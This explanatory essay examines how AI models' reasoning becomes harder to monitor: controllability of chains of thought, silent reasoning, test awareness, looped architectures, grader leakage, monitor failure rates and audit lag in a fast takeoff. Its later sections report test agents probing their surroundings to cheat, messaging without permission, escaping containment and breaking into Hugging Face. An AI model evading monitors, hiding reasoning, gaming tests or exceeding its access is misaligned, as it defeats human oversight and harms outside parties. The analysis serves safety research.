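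The controllability of models' written reasoning rose sharply within months. Because longer reasoning is harder to control, OpenAI compares models on chains of thought of similar length. On those between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. Astra improved on all eight types of instruction. But newer models don't always score higher. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September 2026, scored 23.2%.

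UK AISI's own test gave much higher figures, with Astra following the instruction in 93% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. Both sets of tests show a large increase from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, but the percentages depend heavily on the test used. Even at a fixed length, the comparison may not be entirely fair because models differ in how much they write. The questions that lead one model to write 1,000 tokens may be harder than those that lead another to write the same amount.

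A high score shows that a model can follow harmless instructions about its reasoning, but not that it would disguise a dangerous plan or is inclined to. The overall percentage also combines control over the form of the reasoning with control over its content, which is the greater concern. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-6 Sol followed an instruction to reason in alternating capitals, which a monitor can still understand. In another, OpenAI told it not to reason about the question at all, and it failed to comply.

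Even if a model scores low because it can't control its reasoning, that reasoning may be uninformative, for example because training has made it shorter or harder to read.

### What models can do without writing anything

If a model can solve harder problems without a chain of thought, fewer dangerous tasks will require it to write one. Researchers measure this ability by making the model answer immediately. They also estimate how long each problem takes a person. The model's 50% time horizon is the time a person needs for problems that the model solves half the time.

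In a test of competition maths for OpenAI's system card, UK AISI put this horizon at 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It warned that contamination may have inflated Astra's estimate, because a model may remember an answer instead of working it out if the problem or its solution was in the training data. UK AISI had little time and couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent. It found that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether Astra does so and made no claim about its overall monitorability.

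An independent estimate is similar but very uncertain. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the figure between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. It uses 37 benchmarks in subjects including maths, chess puzzles and programming. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, and there were too few long tasks to show the task length at which it starts to fail. Fitting a curve to the 31 short-answer benchmarks alone gave a horizon of about two and a half hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail them all. This reduced the estimate to about 19 minutes.

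A commenter objected that the assumption had no clear basis. The reply was that Astra does badly on some much shorter puzzles, such as sudoku, so it would be surprising if it could do a 32-hour task without writing anything. This argument is plausible, but the estimate still depends on how many imaginary benchmarks the researchers add. With three, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the estimate is 43 minutes, with a range of 10 minutes to about 5 hours.

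The word "horizon" suggests a sharper limit than the data support. The fitted curve is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

where p is the chance of success after a correction for guessing, t is the time a person needs and h is the 50% horizon. The version with ten imaginary benchmarks has h = 18.7 minutes and k ≈ 0.55. Astra's chance of success is then 80% on tasks of only a minute and a half, but still about 34% on tasks of an hour. The figures also vary enormously between benchmarks. Of the 16 that gave a usable horizon, the lowest was 15 seconds, for a number puzzle, and the highest was 2.6 hours, for spotting sabotage in a record of another model's actions. The middle of the range was only two or three minutes.

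Astra's improvement over earlier models is clearer than its exact horizon. Without a chain of thought, it scored 77% on competition maths, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles about abstract patterns, it scored 92%, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. The same research project earlier predicted that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

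Readers disagreed about what this means for safety. One thought it might make Astra effectively impossible to monitor, since even four minutes of human thought is enough to consider whether to escape and how to look harmless while investigating. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes isn't enough to plan an escape past competent overseers, but called the trend extremely worrying. OpenAI's test with secret maths problems supports the second reader for now, because Astra still couldn't hide work that needed long reasoning. But the first reader's concern still applies to bad intentions that take only a moment to form, and a model can form them repeatedly during a long task.

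### When the model knows it is being tested

All these figures come from tests, and models sometimes recognise a test. OpenAI had its models redo tens of thousands of coding tasks from its own staff and searched their reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. These signs appeared in 8.83% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 4.76% for GPT-6 Sol and 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.75% in the original work.

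These percentages count only suspicions that the model wrote down. The true rates are probably higher, since Anthropic's work with the Jacobian lens has found signs of test awareness in models' activations before the models wrote anything. If a newer model writes down less of its reasoning, it could appear less aware of tests than older models while being more aware.

OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested could explain why GPT-6 Sol seemed better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol had received about 36% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour. When OpenAI excluded every task on which any of the three models had written about being in a test, the reduction was about 37%. Awareness that the models expressed in writing therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but unwritten awareness still could.

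A model that knows it is being tested could reason more openly than it does in real use, which would distort its monitorability scores. There is mild evidence against this for Astra, whose score on one test didn't rise when OpenAI asked it to be easier to monitor. Monitorability is also hard to measure when a model rarely misbehaves in tests, because a monitor then has few cases to detect. OpenAI doesn't report a score on an outcome-property test with fewer than three such cases. Researchers can instruct the model to misbehave, but it may reason differently when following that instruction than when carrying out a plan of its own.

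The main worry in measuring controllability and ability without a chain of thought is sandbagging, where a model deliberately scores low. High scores are harder to fake, as long as they don't come from contamination. Astra's 60.9% therefore shows that it has considerable control over its reasoning. The 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking is weaker evidence that it lacked such control, but earlier models noticed their failures and kept failing, which suggests that most of them really were unable to comply.

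## Why more capable systems can become harder to understand

GPT-6 Astra can solve harder problems than earlier models without writing anything down, and it has more control over what it does write. Developers can avoid these changes only by building less able models if both come from greater ability alone, but they could make different choices if the changes come from particular design and training decisions.

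OpenAI has published the most direct evidence on this. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low, Che and colleagues, 2026) examines how monitorability is affected by pretraining (the initial training on a huge body of text), architecture, reinforcement learning and the use of model-generated data. Inc. Russia reports that the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The researchers used two proxies for monitorability: what a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control its chain of thought when told to.

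Better pretraining and some changes to the architecture made models better at reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

The researchers also call the proxies imperfect. Both measure what a model could leave out of its written reasoning, but a model that could leave steps out may still write them all down. According to Inc. Russia, in some of the tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitoring. The study is therefore better evidence that concealment is becoming easier than that models are concealing more.

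### Better prediction means more silent work

Developers judge pretraining by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token of a text with N tokens, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4. If it always gives 50%, its perplexity is 2, so lower is better.

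We can expect lower perplexity to go with more silent reasoning, because perplexity is something like a measure of how well a model thinks without writing. Suppose a text contains the sentence "The square root of 1,521 is 39." To give "39" a high probability, the model has to work out or remember the answer before it reaches that point, without writing out any steps. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) points out that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model far more capable but doesn't reduce its perplexity.

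The data are consistent with this. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that a model's perplexity after pretraining is strongly correlated with what the finished model can do without a chain of thought. Developers also changed other things between successive models, so the correlation can't fully isolate the effect of perplexity, but there is also a plausible mechanism.

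The best argument for treating opacity as a by-product of capability rests on OpenAI's expectation that the main current methods of checking alignment will degrade further as perplexity falls. Pretraining mostly aims to lower perplexity, so a developer can't stop lowering it and still expect the usual progress.

### Loops between the words

Developers can also let a model compute for longer before each word. A standard Transformer sends each token once through its layers. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped Transformer, sends the result through some of the layers again before it produces the next token. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a model that has four layers and repeats the middle two:

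- standard: word in → 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → word out
- recurrent: word in → 1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4 → word out

A model's depth is the number of layers the data pass through in a row. The standard version has a depth of four. In the recurrent version, the data pass through two layers once and the other two layers three times, so its depth is 2 + (2 × 3) = 8, although it has only four layers' worth of weights.

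The deeper a model is, the less often it has to use its chain of thought as working memory. If a problem needs N dependent steps and a model can do D of them per pass, it has to write down an intermediate result at least

⌈N / D⌉ − 1

times, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a problem of 1,000 steps, doubling the depth from 100 to 200 cuts the minimum from nine notes to four. At a depth of 1,000, the model doesn't need to write anything until it answers.

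By this measure, a loop is no worse for monitoring than extra layers. An ordinary eight-layer model would leave the same gap between words, and developers have added layers for years without anyone objecting. Astral Codex Ten adds that a repeated layer is usually less useful than a new one because it gives the model more time to think but no more room to store knowledge.

Loops are worrying because developers could keep adding them. In the extreme case, called neuralese, a model would do all its reasoning in vectors (lists of thousands of numbers) and write nothing until it had finished. Overseers would then have to rely on interpretability to follow its reasoning. With limited looping, the model still has to write at regular intervals.

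According to Astral Codex Ten, two obstacles currently stand in the way of neuralese. First, each loop uses computing power, so a model with a fixed compute budget has to write fewer tokens if it thinks longer about each one, and past some point the extra thinking isn't worth the lost tokens. Second, models learn to reason in words partly by reading human reasoning, and there is no comparable collection of reasoning in vectors to train on. Neither obstacle is necessarily permanent. Under a fixed budget, limited looping can reduce monitorability in two ways, since more computation happens between the words and the model may write fewer of them.

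### How much the loops matter in Astra

OpenAI hasn't published Astra's design. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a report in The Information, based on an anonymous source, that Astra uses recurrent depth. Kahn (2026) writes in *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* that OpenAI used recurrent depth for only part of the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Hashim notes that Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence.

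If Pachocki is right, Astra is far from neuralese. Doubling the depth roughly halves the number of notes a model needs for a long problem, but the model still needs many. OpenAI also says it has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary or unrelated text. However, outsiders can't check the comparison with GPT-4 because OpenAI never disclosed how many layers that model had.

Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed Astra's decline in monitorability to greater intelligence, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* (2026). OpenAI says that neither the architecture nor any direct pressure on the chain of thought caused the decline.

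*Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) objects that OpenAI's explanation omits changes in the pretraining data, which may now contain many descriptions of AI companies monitoring chains of thought. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a follow-up by the same critic, questions whether recurrent depth played as small a part as OpenAI claims. draganover argues that looping can improve reasoning without a chain of thought beyond what lower perplexity provides. Wang and colleagues likewise found that some architectural changes improve this kind of reasoning, so OpenAI can argue that the effect in Astra was small, but not that architecture has no effect.

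The effect of the added depth may well have been small. In the UK AISI's test, Astra's time horizon without a chain of thought was more than eight times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a large difference to attribute to a depth at most twice that of a model from 2023. But minutes of human work don't correspond directly to steps of computation, and a modest increase in depth might allow a method of solving problems that didn't fit in a shallower model. A clean test would compare two models trained on the same data in the same way, one with loops and one without.

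Korbak's view deserves some weight because he took the design's risks seriously. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* (2026) reports that he and two other safety researchers had warned that OpenAI might be enabling its models to hide their reasoning. OpenAI dismissed all three around the start of October. It said it did so because they had mishandled sensitive information, not because they had raised safety concerns. The researchers dispute this.

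*Astra is hard to monitor* points out that if OpenAI is right and capability alone caused the decline, that would be extremely bad news. Developers could remove a loop from the next model, but they couldn't make it less capable and still sell it.

Some critics also object to the loops no matter how little they contributed. They want a norm that no company ever gives up monitorability for performance and, as Hashim describes it, see any step in that direction as crossing the Rubicon. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". This seems overstated for a doubling of depth but makes more sense as a judgement about precedent. A company can repeat the limit of "within a factor of two" for each new model, and four doublings would make a model 16 times as deep.

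### When the grader can see the reasoning

Training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide its misbehaviour, and developers can create the same incentive by accident. In reinforcement learning, another language model often grades the model's work. If the grader can see the chain of thought, it may lower the score when the model writes something alarming there.

OpenAI aims to avoid this, but disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, four generations of Instant models (GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4), and two mini models. It found no clear reduction in monitorability, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

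Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) examines the evidence on whether accidentally grading models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning made the models harder to monitor. Letting the graders see the reasoning didn't noticeably change their scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its monitorability score. In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately graded chains of thought to see how much pressure would change them. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than the training of any released model, and the properties OpenAI tested did not change substantially.

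Redwood Research mostly accepts OpenAI's conclusion. Its reviewer says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the disclosure had caused him about deploying these models. The remaining concern is about rare statements that nobody measured. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the runs that an affected grader sees, and the grader marks it down each time. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so this would happen in

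0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

of them, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently through a slip in the multiplication.) The model might still learn to stop mentioning the wish, because the total amount of training is enormous, and its monitorability score wouldn't change because its other reasoning would be the same as before.

The reviewer guesses that there is about a 3% chance that the grading suppressed signs of misaligned goals or something similarly concerning. If it did, the chain of thought would probably still reveal any attempt by the model to do something harmful, but people would have lost the earlier warning that it had such goals. This example shows why a stable average score can't rule out the loss of a rare and important confession.

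Anthropic made the same mistake as OpenAI, though both companies were trying to avoid it. Graders could see the chain of thought in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI found its errors by building a system that automatically searches training runs for them, so developers can probably largely prevent this cause of opacity.

Preventing it may not be enough. Redwood Research describes two other routes to the same damage and thinks both could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading:

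- Spillover: a model that learns to make its answers look good may start to make its reasoning look good too, even if no grader ever sees the reasoning.
- Inheritance: developers train new models partly on the outputs of older ones, so a new model may copy reasoning that is hard to monitor.

A commenter on the review added that such copying might be harmful even if the older model's reasoning was easy to monitor, because the new model could learn that a chain of thought is supposed to look nice. Inheritance would be particularly hard to undo because developers who discovered a problem in one model might already have used its outputs to train the next two.

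### Reinforcement learning pushes both ways

By March 2026, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning cut controllability more than tenfold in OLMo-3-7B, a small model with public weights. This seemed promising for monitoring. In November, however, Wang and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning can increase controllability.

Both findings can be true, because "reinforcement learning" covers many kinds of training. The March result came from one small model trained with rewards for answers that a computer could check. That training does not reward a model for obeying instructions about how it reasons. It may even teach the model to ignore them if, for example, avoiding a certain word makes a maths problem harder to solve. Training that rewards a model for following detailed instructions could have the opposite effect. This is a guess, and *Reasoning models struggle to control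 their chains of thought* (2026), a summary of the March research, says the mechanism is still poorly understood.

The models in the March research could follow such instructions outside their chains of thought. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in 61.9% of its final answers but only 2.7% of its chains of thought. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also showed no sign of the coming change, with GPT-5.2 Thinking scoring 0.2% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 0.3% on long chains of thought. The March results suggested that more reinforcement learning would keep controllability low, but Astra showed within six months that this was wrong.

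Researchers outside the large companies have measured monitorability itself and found that it similarly depends on the type of training. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion weights, on different kinds of tasks. They scored monitorability with g-mean², which runs from 0 to 1. The figures below are averages over the two models.

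| Training tasks | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Following instructions | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All types mixed | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Computer code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Maths | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain in monitorability came early. With training only on maths, monitorability would rise and then slip back, while with a mixture of tasks it would keep improving for longer. Xiong and colleagues also tried adding instruction-following tasks at the end. The larger model's best score was 0.639 with these tasks and 0.542 without them, although the version with them also trained for 400 more steps.

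These experiments are evidence against the idea that greater ability always makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. As the larger model got better at code, its reasoning about code tended to become easier to monitor, but as it got better at maths, its reasoning about maths tended to become harder to monitor. However, the models are far smaller than Astra and may be too weak for silent reasoning to matter much.

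Xiong and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in scores to more predictable responses and greater attention to the prompt, so the improvement doesn't mean that the models had come to depend more on their written reasoning. A model that attends more to a hint in the prompt may be more likely to mention it, which helps a monitor, even if the model relies on its chain of thought no more than before.

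Instruction-following tasks may also have a hidden drawback. If they teach a model to obey instructions about its reasoning as well as its answers, they could raise both controllability and monitorability. To find out, researchers would need to track both during the same training run.

Developers can also train for readable reasoning directly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. The researchers measure this with mutual information, which is the amount by which reading the chain of thought C reduces uncertainty about the output Y:

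I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose a model is equally likely to approve or reject a loan, so a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. If the chain of thought always lets the reader predict the decision with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the chain of thought has provided about 0.53 bits of information.

This reward needs no monitor, so it avoids the problem of training a model to satisfy one. The researchers tested it on models whose monitorability they had damaged by compressing the reasoning, training against a monitor, or training on invented documents. The reward improved monitorability in all three cases. It also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models whose monitorability they had not damaged.

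The result is the best evidence so far that developers can choose to make a model more readable. But the reward has a gap, because a chain of thought containing "I will reject this application" is highly informative about the output even if it gives a false reason or none.

### What readable reasoning costs

Developers can also get more readable reasoning by using a smaller model that matches a larger one by reasoning at length. OpenAI calls the extra computing power this takes the "monitorability tax". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large model uses four units of computing power per token and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, while a small one uses one unit per token and needs 6,000 tokens. The small model uses 6,000 units instead of 4,000, or 50% more, and produces six times as much reasoning to monitor. Its users also wait longer unless it writes tokens much faster than the large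 model.

The extra cost and delay might be worthwhile for an agent with access to a company's servers but wasteful for a chatbot that suggests recipes. Inc. Russia notes that they matter most to companies that handle millions of requests. Recurrent depth, by contrast, appeals commercially because, as Hashim explains, it gets more performance out of a smaller and cheaper model, which then has less need to write out its reasoning.

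Each company chooses how readable its models are, but it has to compete on price with companies that may choose differently. A company that pays for longer reasoning has higher costs, and its customers may see no difference in the answers. The pressure will probably grow as models improve, because the more a model can do without writing out its reasoning, the more money a company saves by having it write less. OpenAI said in Astra's system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but Gizmodo notes that the company didn't say how it would define the limit. OpenAI has since reported that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is harder to monitor in some tests (Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

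### Opacity outside the model

A group of AI systems can become harder to understand even if none of its models changes. Thousands of agents can write millions of pages of reasoning. Astral Codex Ten points out that nobody can read that much as fast as it is written, so people have to delegate the reading to other AI systems, which make mistakes too.

These AI monitors can miss more violations when they are given more to read. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a security simulation in which the UK AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to look for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought.

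This is the opposite of OpenAI's earlier finding that GPT-5 Thinking generally monitored best when it saw everything. Perhaps a persuasive explanation in the chain of thought led the monitor to pass an action it would otherwise have flagged. But OpenAI's system card doesn't explain the drop or say how many records the UK AISI used, so it would be a mistake to generalise from these percentages.

The UK AISI also warns of correlated failures, because models from the same family may have the same blind spots. Suppose a company has two monitors that each miss 19% of violations. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 0.19 × 0.19, or about 3.6%. If they always make the same mistakes, the company still misses 19%. Monitors from different developers would be better, but OpenAI temporarily asked the UK AISI to process Astra's full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. The UK AISI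 said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

Agents that talk to one another are hard to monitor for a different reason. A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could exchange messages, so ten agents have 45 pairs and 1,000 agents have 499,500. A monitor that reads each agent's chain of thought separately may see only reasonable steps. For example, one agent might collect passwords for a migration, another might open a connection for a test, and a third might copy some files as a backup. Together these steps could be routine maintenance or a theft, and there may be no single chain of thought that shows which. Hashim reports that many people think better chain-of-thought monitoring would have let OpenAI stop its agents' attack on Hugging Face much sooner. For a group of agents, that monitoring would have to follow the work from one agent to the next.

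Systems can also become harder to understand because people lose the skills needed to interpret them. Horvitz and West raised the concern in *Science* in June 2026 that human skill fades without practice. An experienced engineer who could follow a log in 2026 might be unable to follow the same log in 2030 if AI had written and debugged all the code in between. New engineers may never acquire the skill, because they would normally learn it by doing the easier tasks that companies now give to AI.

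This kind of decline is easy to miss because the work continues and the reviewers keep approving it. If they rely on an AI's summary of each change, they may gradually lose the ability to tell when the summary is wrong. A company could check for this by planting known errors in the AI's work and recording how many its staff find without AI help. It could also reserve some real tasks for people to do unaided, though this costs money, as readable reasoning does, and costs more as the AI gets better at those tasks.

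## What a fast takeoff does to inspection and oversight

If AI improved slowly, people could deal with much of this opacity by keeping up their engineers' skills, building better monitors and finishing one audit before training the next model. In a fast takeoff they would have weeks or months to do all of this. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the problem as a gap between two quantities that change over time:

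G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI stands for the consequential things AI systems can do, and C_control for the combined ability of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems. The two have no common unit, so the formula is only shorthand. A widening gap isn't necessarily dangerous if people started with a large margin of control. The main question is whether oversight speeds up as much as AI does.

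### How fast AI is improving

METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks AI systems can do, based on how long those tasks take a person. According to GovAI, it doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. In 2023, the best systems managed tasks that take a person a few seconds, and they can now do AI research tasks that take experts hours or days. If the recent trend continues, they could do projects that take a person several months by mid-2028, though GovAI calls such extrapolations tentative.

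AI's share of AI research is growing quickly. Anthropic's systems completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Their share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had released that met the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The companies produced all of these figures themselves, and the share of code that AI writes is weak evidence of who had the ideas. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete.

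AI progress doesn't yet sustain itself. GovAI concludes that the productivity gains from automated research are still below the level at which progress would keep accelerating without more human labour or computing power, though newer systems are probably getting close. What would happen after full automation depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. GovAI models this with an equation for software quality, A:

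(1/A) dA/dt = c · A^(λ − β)

The left side is the growth rate of A, and c is a constant. λ measures how much additional research labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. The equation assumes that AI does all the research and that the AI workforce grows in proportion to software improvements. Each improvement speeds up the next if λ/β, which GovAI calls r, is above 1, and progress slows if r is below 1.

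Averaging estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, AI would be making a year's worth of progress at today's pace in about five weeks.

The evidence that software alone could cause an intelligence explosion is weak. For two of the three research areas, the 90% range for r extends below 1. The data also come from years in which computing power grew quickly, which may have made software research look more productive than it was. The limited data on computing power suggest that software alone couldn't cause one if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody knows whether they do.

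Training runs can also take three months or more. Such delays would slow a takeoff and give overseers more time. A company that has to wait three months for its next model can use those months to study the current one. It would lose that time if it found ways to keep improving the same model without a long new training run, which GovAI considers possible.

### Audits that finish too late

Suppose an audit takes L months and AI's capability doubles every D months. When the audit ends, the most capable systems will have improved by a factor of

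2^(L/D)

The middle column below applies this to a three-month audit. The last column gives the longest audit during which capability would grow by at most 25%.

| Doubling time | Growth during a three-month audit | Longest audit for 25% growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | 1.35 times | 69 days |
| 4 months | 1.68 times | 39 days |
| 3 months | 2 times | 29 days |
| 1 month | 8 times | 10 days |

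When the length of tasks that AI systems could handle doubled every seven months, a three-month audit described a model that was slightly out of date. If that length doubled every month, the auditors would be reporting on a system that could handle one-hour tasks when the newest one could handle eight-hour tasks.

A model with eight times the time horizon isn't necessarily eight times as dangerous, and the audit is still correct about the model the auditors examined. The delay causes harm when a developer is already using a newer model, or when people treat the old audit as evidence about the newer model. Developers can avoid both problems by waiting for the auditors, which adds three months per model.

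In GovAI's equation, the doubling time keeps shrinking. After the 17 months, it would be under two weeks, and the equation would reach infinity less than two months later, before a three-month audit could finish. GovAI notes that real constraints rule out infinite progress. But even if the pace stayed at ten times today's, AI software would improve about 100-fold during the audit.

### Tools that stop working

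Ngo thinks AI researchers have an easier job than neuroscientists because they can record everything in a network. But neuroscientists have the advantage that the human brain's basic design hasn't changed in a century, so a finding from 1926 can still be useful. Researchers who spend a year learning to interpret one AI model may have to start again when developers change the design.

How much researchers lose when a new model replaces an old one depends on the tool. A probe works only on the model whose activations it was trained on, because the same activation values represent something different in the next model. Researchers can train a new probe the same way if the new model is similar enough and they still have suitable examples. Retraining a chain-of-thought monitor won't help if the new model has stopped writing down its reasoning.

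After people adapt an inspection tool to a new model, they also need to test whether it still works. If adapting and testing take two months in total and a new model arrives every six months, overseers have a tested tool for the latest model for four months out of every six. If a new model arrives every three months, they have one for a third of the time. If models arrive every two months or faster, they never have one.

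Behavioural tests can also become obsolete. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. Mowshowitz suspects that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading over time. This is plausible, but the scores alone can't confirm it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this awareness alongside the question of how well fixed tests reflect real use. OpenAI also monitors models during training and deployment and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. These methods should stay useful for longer than a fixed test because they don't depend on one set of questions that a later model may recognise.

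### More work than people can read

OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, according to an estimate in GovAI's paper. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so a person reading 250 words a minute gets through about 160,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Reading everything would take more than 60 million people. Much of this capacity goes to ordinary customers, and overseers don't need to read everything it produces for them. But automated research could use a lot of it too. GovAI estimates that one company's computing power could support a workforce equivalent to millions of top researchers if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems.

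Using an AI monitor to select what people read doesn't automatically solve the problem. Imagine that a company's agents produce 720,000 transcripts a day, of which 10 show something dangerous. Its monitor detects 95% of the dangerous ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest:

- real alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- false alarms: 719,990 × 0.01 ≈ 7,200

Checking these alerts at ten minutes each takes about 1,200 hours a day, or 150 eight-hour shifts. Only about one alert in 760 is real, so the checkers would probably start to dismiss alerts without looking properly. The monitor would still miss a dangerous transcript every other day.

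If the agents' output grew tenfold, the company would need 1,500 shifts. Reducing false alarms helps far more than improving detection. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would leave the checkers with about 80 alerts a day, which two people could handle.

Some companies already struggle with the volume of data they have to review. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* reports that OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once, which generate so much data that its staff sometimes can't keep up. The Record reports that after agents attacked Hugging Face, the platform's security team had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. The team tried to use leading AI models to analyse them, but the models' safety filters blocked the work. Anyone who plans to rely on AI inspectors in an emergency should check beforehand that the models will do the analysis.

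### Flaws that pass to successors

A system that helps to build its successor can pass on its flaws. In GovAI's terms, a misaligned system could "poison" the successor's development. It might do so deliberately, for example by choosing training examples that reward its own goals. The system can also pass on flaws by accident. An AI that takes shortcuts may write tests that accept shortcuts, and a model trained with those tests will learn to take them.

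Delay makes inheritance worse because it lets more generations pass between inspections. Let a flaw have a 90% chance of passing from each model to the next, and let each inspection have a 50% chance of finding it. If people inspect all four models that come after the first flawed one, the chance that the fourth still has the flaw and nobody has found it is

(0.9 × 0.5)⁴ ≈ 4%

If they have time to inspect only the fourth, the chance is

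0.9⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 33%

This assumes that each inspection is an independent chance to find the flaw. If the tool can't detect that kind of flaw, inspecting more often doesn't help.

Even when inspectors find the flaw in the fourth model, they still have to work out which of the earlier models it came from and check everything those models produced, including the training data, the code and possibly the inspection tools. GovAI warns that people could lose the expertise for this work as AI takes over more of the research.

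A model can develop bad habits during training without anyone noticing. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal research model called IM1. In a training run that contributed to IM1, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for ways to cheat, and training reinforced the behaviour. They also communicated without permission more often as the run went on. OpenAI measured both trends only after IM1 had caused a serious incident. It doesn't claim that the training run was the incident's sole cause, but plotting these rates at the time would have given an early warning.

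### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models. Ajeya Cotra, who helped to investigate the incident independently, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company had started tens of thousands of agents on the test. Some left the environment that was supposed to contain them and broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly in an attempt to cheat on the test. OpenAI's account gives these dates:

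- Late May: an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages without permission, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- 5 July: the company opened a security incident after the agents' activity had caused an outage. The people leading the response didn't know about the messages or understand their importance, and the tests resumed.
- 8 July: agents regained access to the internet.
- 11 July: agents broke into Hugging Face.
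- 16 July: Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.
- 19 July: an OpenAI security alert flagged suspicious activity, and the company began to stop the tests.
- 20 July: OpenAI connected its agents to the attack.

The alert that led OpenAI to act came eight days after the break-in and nearly eight weeks after the first observation. The agents did in a few hours what would have taken a skilled human hacker weeks, according to a Bloomberg report that The Decoder summarises.

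The delay had little to do with opaque models. One agent wrote in its chain of thought that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued. OpenAI had monitors that could read such reasoning and already used them on much of its training and internal coding work, but not on these tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. The agents left a readable trace, but nobody read it in time, and those who had seen part of it didn't get the information to the people who could have stopped the tests.

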